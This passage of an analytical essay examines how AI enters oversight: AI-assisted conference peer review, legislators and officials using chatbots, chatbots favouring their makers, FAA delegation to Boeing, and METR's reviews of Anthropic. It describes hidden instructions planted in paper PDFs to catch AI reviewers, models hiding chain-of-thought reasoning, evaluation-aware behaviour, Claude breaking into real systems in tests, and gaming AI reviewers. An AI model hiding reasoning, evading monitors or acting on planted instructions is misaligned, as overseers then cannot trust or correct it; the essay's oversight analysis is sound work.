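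Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for AI feedback, and 18,946 received it; most of the others didn't seem to need any. Reviewers then revised 26.6% of the reviews that had received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, though the team had chosen cases where the reviewer adopted most of the advice. Neither average scores nor acceptance rates changed significantly.

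It isn't surprising that the reviewers' scores stayed the same, since they had already reached a judgment without AI, and the AI commented mainly on how they had expressed it. The result is reassuring about this kind of help, but we can infer little from it about reviewers who ask a chatbot what is wrong with a paper before reading it.

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) used the detector GPTZero to estimate that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 with AI assistance. These reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a ten-point scale, than other reviews of the same paper. The researchers then matched papers that had one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had none, and whose other reviewers had given the same scores. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be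 accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

These reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may already have been more generous. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. The models could also have raised the scores, because they tend to score generously. When Fichtl and colleagues had three models score 50 papers from ICLR 2026, the models' averages ranged from 6.8 to 7.9, while the human reviewers' average for the same papers was 4.3. If reviewers in 2024 had copied scores this inflated, the difference would have been much larger than 0.14, so presumably most didn't.

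The three studies may not disagree. ICML compared two policies, ICLR 2025 tested comments on finished reviews, and Russo Latona and colleagues compared reviews by whether AI seemed to have helped write them, which could mean anything from fixing the grammar to writing the whole review. The effect Russo Latona and colleagues found is also small. Their 0.14 points would be about 0.08 on ICML's six-point scale, which the ICML experiment could easily have missed, though a difference that size could still determine whether some borderline papers are accepted.

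### How many reviews AI writes

Reviewers now commonly have AI write their entire reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that AI wrote 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full and was involved to some degree in more than half of all the reviews. Reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, as they had in 2024. After complaints about such reviews, ICLR reminded people that they had to disclose any use of a language model and were responsible for what it produced.

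Pangram sells AI detectors, so it has an interest in these figures. But when it ran the same detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT came out, the detector labelled none of them as fully AI-generated, so the 21% is unlikely to include many reviews that people wrote unaided. Lighter uses are harder to classify. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a study in which five detectors often labelled reviews as AI-written that people had written themselves and only polished with AI, which ICML's permissive policy allowed.

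*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* describes the accuracy of AI-text detectors as "far from perfect". The organisers ran two detectors on every review, told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and left the area chairs to judge the quality of those reviews.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML detected reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. The organisers hid instructions in the PDFs of papers, telling any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person was very unlikely to use both by accident. This method identified 795 reviews by 506 people. Of these people, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they had submitted.

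Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000. They acknowledge that the trap may catch only the most careless users, who give a model the whole file and paste its output into their review. The trap flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, although 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted using AI.

All these methods test the text for signs of AI use, but a review's independence depends on where the judgment came from. A detector may flag a reviewer who reaches her own verdict and has a chatbot tidy up her English. It probably won't flag one who asks the chatbot for the paper's main weaknesses and then describes them in her own words, even though an area chair who wants a second opinion is getting the chatbot's instead of hers.

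### Whether AI reviews share errors

If several reviewers took their views from AI, those views would probably be similar. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Criticisms from different models also overlap more than those from different human reviewers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared criticisms of papers from Nature and related journals. Two criticisms of the same paper matched 20.9% of the time when they came from different models, but only 3.4% when they came from different human reviewers.

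Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores in AI-generated reviews. For a pair of papers, one accepted and one rejected, the average human score would rank the accepted one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI-generated score. This comparison somewhat favors the human scores, because area chairs read the reviews before deciding, and ICLR had told them which ones looked AI-generated.

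Models may agree on a criticism because it is correct, so planted errors make a better test. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that ten AI reviewing systems caught only partly overlapping sets of planted errors in astrophysics papers, with an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli found almost the same correlation among nine AI judges, and by the same formula the ten systems would provide about 2.2 independent votes. Part of the correlation presumably arises because some errors are easier to spot, which would affect human reviewers too.

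Other evidence suggests that models can differ substantially. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), the correlation between two models' rankings of 150 papers ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Reviewers who consult different models may therefore keep some independence that they would lose if they all consulted the same one. But many reviewers use the same tool. When reviewers in the ICML survey named the tools they had used, 53% of the mentions were of ChatGPT, 23% of Claude and 15% of Gemini. If two reviewers picked their tools independently at those rates, they would choose the same one more than a third of the time, although perhaps in different versions.

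Independent reviews also help only if their disagreements reach the person who combines them. ICML gave area chairs no specific rules about AI, and 47% of those who answered the survey had used it in that role. Nearly half of those who described their use said it had helped them synthesise the reviewers' views. If an AI summary leaves out one reviewer's doubts about the statistics, it makes no difference that she reached them without AI.

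But people can share a blind spot even without AI. Kim, Deng and colleagues mention an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find some flaws of this kind. An AI that pointed out such flaws could reduce shared error if reviewers checked its output.

### When the papers are about AI safety

Conferences such as ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS review much of the research on AI safety, including methods for testing and monitoring models. Other overseers may therefore rely on studies whose reviewers used the same AI tools they use. The paper by Baumann and colleagues appeared at ICML 2026, but it was a position paper, and ICML had banned everyone reviewing those from using AI.

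Suppose a paper reports that a new AI monitor catches 95% of sabotage, but the result is wrong because some of the test transcripts were also in the monitor's training data. All three reviewers ask the same chatbot to check the experiments, and it overlooks the duplication. (In the ICML survey, 41% of reviewers under the permissive policy said they had used AI to check technical correctness, a use the policy didn't mention.) The conference accepts the paper, and an evaluator at a government institute adopts the monitor. A regulator then asks whether the institute's methods are sound, and learns that experts have reviewed them. The regulator is relying on three reviewers and an institute whose judgments all depend on what one chatbot noticed.

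Peer review also matters outside science. Russo Latona and colleagues point out that advisory bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change prioritize peer-reviewed research, and that such research has a special status in court.

Authors could also exploit reviewers' reliance on AI. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model papers with AI reviews of them and asked it to rewrite the papers. AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions an average of 0.45 points higher, although the science was the same. According to Baumann and colleagues, someone with a weak safety result could do this without breaking any current conference policy.

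Much of the evidence that overseers use, including system cards and most reports by outside evaluators, never goes through peer review. People may also discover that a published method is faulty when they try it. But an evaluator can find out what the sabotage monitor misses only if she has transcripts that she knows contain sabotage. Souly and colleagues had no confirmed cases to tune their own grader on, so they would have had trouble checking the monitor.

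## Legislators and officials who use AI to decide AI policy

Many legislators and officials use AI themselves or have staff who do. When they set rules for AI, they may be taking advice from a product that the rules would affect. A regulator who trusts peer-reviewed methods may also depend on AI without knowing it, if the reviewers used it.

### Where AI can enter a decision

Suppose a legislator is considering a bill that would require outside safety tests for new AI models. Her aide asks a chatbot for a briefing and a list of people to invite to a hearing. The aide also has it summarise thousands of public comments, and it drafts the legislator's speech and some of the bill's text. Finally, the legislator asks the chatbot how she should vote.

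Bias would be fairly easy to see in the last step, even though that step sounds the most alarming. If the chatbot advises the legislator to vote against the bill, she can ask for its reasons, and she knows which company made it. Bias in the legal text could be subtler, for example if a definition happens to exempt one company's models, but lawyers and opponents can at least read every word.

Bias in an AI-generated briefing, summary or witness list is hard to notice because readers would have to know what was left out. If a chatbot suggested six respectable witnesses but omitted a seventh who would have criticised its maker, the list would still look normal. A Republican congressional aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. There is no sign that those suggestions were slanted, but nobody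 could have told from the list alone.

AI can also make legislators less dependent on slanted information from other people. Monique Priestley, a Vermont state representative, told The Economist (2026) that she uses AI to check lobbyists' claims during hearings and has caught some lobbyists lying.

### AI-drafted bills in the US House

In the best-known American case, Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (August 2026) described a flood of AI-generated proposals reaching the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. Congressional staff and outside groups had written many of the proposals with Claude or ChatGPT, and many were full of errors. The article drew on interviews with eight people who work or have worked with the office. One, who had advised the office on AI, said its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted legislation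 than they would spend drafting it from scratch.

That is one anonymous person's estimate, but Gizmodo reports that the office received 72% more requests for legislation in 2025 than two years earlier. AI probably explains some of the increase, since it makes proposals easier to write, but the figure doesn't show how much. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office has 59% more lawyers than it had three Congresses ago, but their average experience has fallen by 22%. More than half have worked there for less than a decade.

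This is evidence of errors and extra work, not of drafts favouring AI companies. Many of the drafts presumably have nothing to do with AI.

If an AI-written draft were biased, the lawyers' corrections might not remove the bias. They are nonpartisan drafters, so they would presumably correct a wrong citation but leave the policy to the member who asked for the bill. Fixing citations also leaves them less time to check whether a definition does what that member intended.

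### Cases from Canada and South Korea

In October 2025, Canada's industry department, ISED, asked the public for comments on a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department analysed the responses with a pipeline of models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are companies that the strategy could affect (the next section discusses agencies that depend on the firms they regulate).

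People checked the pipeline's work at several stages. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* reports that ISED wanted at least 90% of responses sorted correctly, but didn't explain how it decided what counted as correct. Even at 90%, the pipeline could have misfiled around 6,000 responses. If the mistakes were random, they would hardly have changed the overall picture.

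A more worrying possibility is that the categories were biased. Suppose many people wrote that the government shouldn't buy AI at all, and the pipeline filed their comments under "responsible use". A reviewer might find each of those choices reasonable, but the minister would still read that the public wanted responsible use, even though many people had opposed buying AI.

There is no proof that anything like this happened. But according to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the department also used the pipeline's output in writing its report and took some passages directly from it. The law professor Michael Geist objected to the result and, in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), accused the government of omitting some of what the consultation had found. Journalists could investigate because ISED had published the full data. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s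 AI consultation* counted keywords in the submissions and concluded that the public was divided. This method is crude, since someone who mentions jobs may be hopeful or afraid, but its errors are at least unlikely to match a language model's.

In South Korea, President Lee Jae Myung consulted AI more openly. In October 2026 he cited Google's Gemini in support of his view that the heads of investigative agencies should be allowed to attend Cabinet meetings. Opposition politicians objected that AI answers shouldn't guide government decisions, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). The question had nothing to do with AI policy, and Lee may well have held his view before he consulted Gemini. If so, the danger is the one Koyuturk and colleagues studied, that a chatbot repeats its user's opinion and the user mistakes this for a second opinion.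 Lee's critics could object because he named his source, but it would have been harder to object if an aide had used Gemini to write his briefing.

### Whether chatbots favour their makers

There is little direct evidence on how chatbots answer questions about AI regulation. Researchers know more about how models discuss the companies that made them.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They asked about each story in up to 25 ways, such as whether it was accurate or a reason to boycott the company. AI judges then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company. The analysis accounted for how damaging each story was and how lenient each model was in general.

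Finke and Casper found that models from four companies were more favourable to their own company than to others. The difference was about 0.6 points for xAI's models, 0.3 for DeepSeek's, 0.2 for Anthropic's and 0.14 for OpenAI's. They found no such effect for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The newest models from the four companies showed the least bias, which might be a real improvement or might mean they were better at recognising a test.

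Two of the 25 prompts were about regulation, but Finke and Casper do not report results for them separately. In one example, a user shows DeepSeek V4 Pro an article in which OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asks whether this is a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model's answer is no, because the claim is unproven and comes from a competitor. A legislator could reasonably accept that answer. Finke and Casper chose it because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek, but the legislator could not know that from one conversation.

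A slant can also affect which evidence a model mentions. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for research papers to help choose between an interesting job and a better-paid one at another company. The user wants papers and short summaries without a recommendation, much as an aide might when requesting a briefing. One paper argues that employees can make a dull job more interesting. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic.

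In another test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT models showed no bias towards their maker in either test, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank models, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. They also describe many of the effects as small.

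Mr Roe, whom The Economist interviewed, occasionally runs the same prompt ten or a hundred times to find the right answer. This won't expose a slant, because every answer comes from the same model. He would learn more by changing the company's name in the prompt and comparing the answers, which is how Betley and colleagues found the bias.

Officials can also remove names from material before giving it to an AI. When Canada's government used Microsoft Copilot to summarise comments on a separate AI strategy, for its public service, staff first removed the names of people and companies, according to the Government of Canada's *Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, AI agents gave better marks to answers that supposedly came from certain models, but stopped doing so when told to load only the questions and answers. Removing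 names won't help if a model is biased towards AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that changing a job title to an AI-related one raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%, with every other detail the same. A legislator using such a model to decide how much to spend on AI training might overestimate its value.

None of this shows whether chatbots favour strict or loose regulation of AI, and asking them may not be a reliable way to find out. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) cites findings that models' political positions change when they can answer freely instead of choosing from a list, and that their abstract positions don't predict how they vote on actual referendums. A model could endorse "stronger AI regulation" in a questionnaire and still write a discouraging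 summary of a particular bill.

Researchers would also need to decide what counts as bias towards AI companies. A large developer might benefit from costly safety rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow, so a chatbot that supported such rules might be helping its maker. A better test would use several real bills that help some AI companies and hurt others, and check whether each model's summaries are more favourable to the bills that help its own developer.

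### Whether writing with AI changes the writer's mind

Listeners can easily judge a slanted speech, but drafting it with AI might also change the writer's own views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society, some of them with a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions these people expressed in the post, and their answers to a survey afterwards moved in the same direction.

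According to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people in total, published in March 2026. Their topics were closer to a legislator's work and included the death penalty and voting rights for felons. The assistant only offered to complete people's sentences, but this changed their opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did. One possible reason, given in Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, is that people had in effect written the biased views themselves.

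The participants didn't notice the change. Telling them about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't make the change any smaller, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. This weakens the case for a remedy that Finke and Casper suggest, in which models disclose their own conflict of interest to users. Such a warning might help somebody weighing a chatbot's advice, but it may do little for somebody writing with one.

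It's unclear how far these results apply to legislators. The researchers deliberately slanted the assistants, probably much more than ordinary chatbots are slanted on AI policy. A politician who has argued about an issue for twenty years may also be harder to move than a volunteer in an experiment. And aides often write the speeches, so the aide's opinion may be the one that shifts. At least one aide already avoids this risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a staffer named Broome who uses Claude to find a reporter's email address, but won't use it to produce anything in her boss's name.

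### Regulating AI without using it

Other people complain that legislators use AI too little. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors, including the chairs of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees, said they had never or rarely used AI. One House Democrat called the situation absurd and argued that anyone overseeing AI has to use it regularly.

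Legislators have a good reason to use AI, since using a technology is one way to learn about it. Congressional staff who use chatbots know that chatbots sometimes make up bills. Somebody who tries each new model on the same task can see how quickly models are improving, while a written briefing may be out of date within months. Direct use can also make a legislator more independent, because otherwise she has to rely on other people's accounts of what AI can do, and AI companies' lobbyists are eager to provide them.

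Senator Tim Kaine said that he has read a lot about AI and trusts his own judgment more. Representative Frank Pallone compared AI to heroin, which legislators don't need to try before regulating it. The comparison works for deciding whether a harm exists, which people can often do from hospital records or accident reports, but it works less well for the details of a rule. For example, seeing chatbots make mistakes helps legislators write a sensible requirement that chatbots warn people about them.

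Kaine's experience also supports the critics. The only AI he said he was familiar with was a tool that summarises email chains and often gets them wrong. Someone who judged AI by that tool would not guess that models can formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

An hour with a chatbot would show a legislator little of what evaluators see when they test a model's hacking skills, because ordinary users see a polite product with safeguards. Legislators need expert advice to understand those skills, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) calls for Congress to rebuild the technical office it lost in 1995. Avoiding AI also doesn't guarantee unassisted judgment, because a senator who has never opened a chatbot may still read briefings that an aide wrote with one.

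The two complaints are compatible, because a legislator can learn about AI by using it and still not ask it what the rules should be. She could test a chatbot on a subject she knows well, such as her own district, where she would notice its mistakes. She could then make up her mind about the safety-testing bill before asking any AI about it.

### The California proposal

In December 2026, NPR reported that Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7. The amendment would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law made in violation of that rule. It would need a two-thirds majority in both houses of the legislature and then the approval of voters.

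The proposal would still let legislators use AI for research and to compare or summarise laws, and Krell wouldn't forbid all use of it in drafting either. She argues that human experience is essential to good lawmaking and that people should be clear about what they won't hand over to a machine. Two law professors raised other concerns with NPR. Ryan Calo said that legislators who depend on AI may never learn how to write laws, and Cary Coglianese said that they may stop thinking problems through.

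Calo also warned that a law against using AI has to be precise about who can't use what. Krell didn't explain how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human judgment. Legislators vote on every law, so if a vote counts as human judgment, the amendment would never apply. Otherwise, a court would have to find out how much thought legislators gave a text before they voted for it. Tests for AI-written text wouldn't show that, just as they can't show whether a conference reviewer reached her own verdict. People who lost the vote on a law would also have a new reason to claim that AI wrote it.

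The amendment allows AI research and summaries, so it would do little about the steps where bias is hardest to see. If an AI summary led most legislators to misunderstand a bill, they would still be making the decision themselves.

Coglianese, despite his concerns, thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking, since people have biases too. Staff already draft many bills, and lobbyists write others that legislators adopt with few changes. Krell's amendment could therefore strike down a law because its sponsor copied it from a chatbot without thinking, but not a law copied just as thoughtlessly from a lobbyist.

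## Regulators and outside evaluators who depend on the companies they check

A legislature that keeps copying lobbyists' bills may be an example of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the rules or the agency meant to restrain it to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), thought this was the usual outcome because companies have much more at stake in a rule than any single voter does. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), call regulation captured only if it repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public and the industry worked to bring this about. An agency that is merely short of staff isn't captured by their definition, even if companies benefit.

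The crudest methods of capture are bribes and promises of well-paid jobs, but capture can also work through information and expertise, without anyone lying or breaking the law. The law professor Wendy Wagner (2010) described "information capture", in which companies send an agency so much technical material that hardly anyone outside the industry can follow the debate. James Kwak, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the assumptions of the industry people they know and respect.

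An agency can lose its institutional independence in this way while keeping all its legal powers. For example, a food inspector might have the power to close any factory that sells contaminated meat, but rely on tests the factories run themselves because her own laboratory has shut. She will still make good decisions if the factories are honest, but she will have no reason to close one that falsifies its results.

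### What the FAA left to Boeing

For decades, the FAA has let private engineers do some of the work of certifying aircraft. It used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers, and these engineers dealt directly with the agency. In 2009 it moved Boeing to a system in which the company chose and managed the engineers and the FAA supervised them as a unit. The unit came to include about 1,500 Boeing employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

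It was reasonable for the FAA to delegate this work to Boeing, whose engineers knew the aircraft better than FAA staff could. Flying had also become much safer during the decades when the FAA delegated such work. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The trouble came from MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing first described it to the FAA as a system for rare high-speed manoeuvres that would move the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and allowed a single sensor to trigger it. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the extension, but key certification engineers and the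 officials who set pilot training requirements said they didn't.

On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. A federal advisory committee judged the system sound. In 2019, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators concluded that extensive delegation need not be unsafe if the regulator stays involved, but that the FAA hadn't understood MCAS well enough to independently assess Boeing's checks on it. The House transportation committee's 2020 report was harsher. It described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would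 respond in about four seconds. Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA knew of the test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

Ignorance only partly explains the FAA's decisions. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued a warning to pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It could have grounded the MAX at any time, but did so only after the second crash, later than most other countries.

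The FAA could probably have delegated most of those 91 plans safely. Its mistake was to rely on Boeing's early description of MCAS when deciding how closely to review it, without a reliable way to learn when that description was no longer true.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual members of units like Boeing's, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The agency can't delegate the safety assessment of critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react. But the FAA continues to delegate, and in 2024 an expert panel set up under the new law found that Boeing could still retaliate against members of its unit, for example through their pay.

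### Invitations, records and colleagues

Most outside evaluators of AI have less power than the FAA had. They can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, and the developer also decides how long they get and whether they can read the model's reasoning. (The EU's AI Act does give the European Commission power to demand access to general-purpose models.)

They also depend on the developer to find the relevant records, and an evaluator who receives a company's files will usually miss whatever the company missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had got onto the internet and broken into real systems. The search found three incidents, which the company disclosed in July, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff noticed those transcripts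 only in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Nobody seems to have hidden anything, and METR's request helped bring the fourth incident to light.

Evaluators also get their expertise from the industry. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, both used to work at OpenAI. Institutes could hardly evaluate frontier models without such people. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the ties go too far, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant this close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

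### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers the first, is unusually clear about what a reviewer in this position can check. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report under a nondisclosure agreement and reviewed METR's text before publication, but did not change it.

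METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to hide it, which would falsely reassure people who read the chain of thought. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

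So METR corrected a claim that outsiders could not have tested. But Anthropic did the second investigation itself, and METR couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the model. METR planned to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, and had done one interview when it published. This kind of review works fairly well when an honest company has made a mistake, but it would be a weak defence against a company that wanted to deceive.

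METR's reviews in 2026 were more critical. In March it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. However, it called several of the supporting claims weak, pointed to mildly misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. In May it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR again agreed with the conclusion but said the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no".

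A reviewer that relies on a company's goodwill can therefore criticise the company in public. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusions while faulting the evidence largely because it had information from elsewhere. In March it gave weight to the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May it cited its own tests and the lack of reports that the model had automated research in any important field, and said that it would otherwise probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A model that only the company's employees can use has no such public record.

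In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly agreed that the risk had been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their review solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but let the review appear without redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

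This is to Anthropic's credit, but it's limited evidence about the veto. Readers see only the reviews that a company allows, and a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften a draft before anyone objects. There is no sign here that Anthropic blocked a review or that a reviewer softened one.

The terms had changed by November, when METR published a much deeper investigation. Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team also received company hardware and a place to work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had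 between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing ways to speed up AI research might worsen the risk under review. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because a second team can't review the same evidence to see whether it would reach a different view.

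Even so, readers learned things that Anthropic's public report hadn't told them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

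Outside evaluators can sometimes publish reports without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies held back nothing important to its conclusions. The report examined whether AI agents might go rogue inside the companies, and a study of that may reveal fewer trade secrets than a study of how quickly a company is progressing.

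Gyges also complains that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, a complaint that critical reviews can't answer. METR knew a great deal by November, but it can't order anyone to do anything. The FAA had the opposite problem with Boeing, because it had authority but didn't know enough to use it well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses the suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could put the full evidence in front of people with legal power without publishing it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that anyone can build safety standards on judgments whose basis outsiders can't see.

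Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, but it could not have done the November assessment without the company's data and staff. Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, Accenture announced that it would train about 30,000 of its employees to use Claude and help clients adopt it. A ban on owning shares wouldn't cover that kind of commercial interest in Claude.

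### Agencies that use the companies' models

AI companies also sell their products to governments, often very cheaply. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, announced that federal agencies could buy ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for the same price, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. Such prices make it easy for an agency to start using a product, but once it has built its work around that product, it may find it hard to stop when the price goes up.

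Many of these uses don't conflict with the agency's job. The Food and Drug Administration's assistant Elsa, which reportedly runs on Anthropic's Claude, helps staff read documents from drug companies. If it makes a mistake about a drug trial, patients may suffer, but Anthropic has nothing to gain.

The British case is closer because the same department has been OpenAI's customer and partner while housing the institute that tests its models. The AI Security Institute, which tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department also developed Humphrey, a set of tools for civil servants that has used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI on using AI in public services and sharing technical information with the institute.

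In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about companion chatbots. The commission, like other agencies, was eligible for the $1 ChatGPT offer, but that doesn't show that anyone used ChatGPT on the inquiry.

The evidence from evaluators is firmer. At least one public body has tested a company's models with that company's own model. Souly and colleagues reported that the AI Security Institute used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to run the simulations in which it tested Claude models for sabotage. METR, which is not a government agency, did something similar. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens to use its models for the November assessment, and that METR spent most of them on analysing data. METR also acknowledges using tokens from AI companies for evaluations, research and engineering. It gives technical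 assistance to the European AI Office as well, so a mistake it picked up from one of these models could reach a regulator that had never used the model.

These cases involve testing and data analysis, and neither institution let a company's model decide what to conclude about the company. The sabotage study had human reviewers, and METR had records and interviews. It is hard to say how much the tools affected the results unless somebody repeats the analysis with a different model. That would be especially useful for the August risk report because, according to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude also reviewed part of the company's assessment.

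### What a shared tool adds

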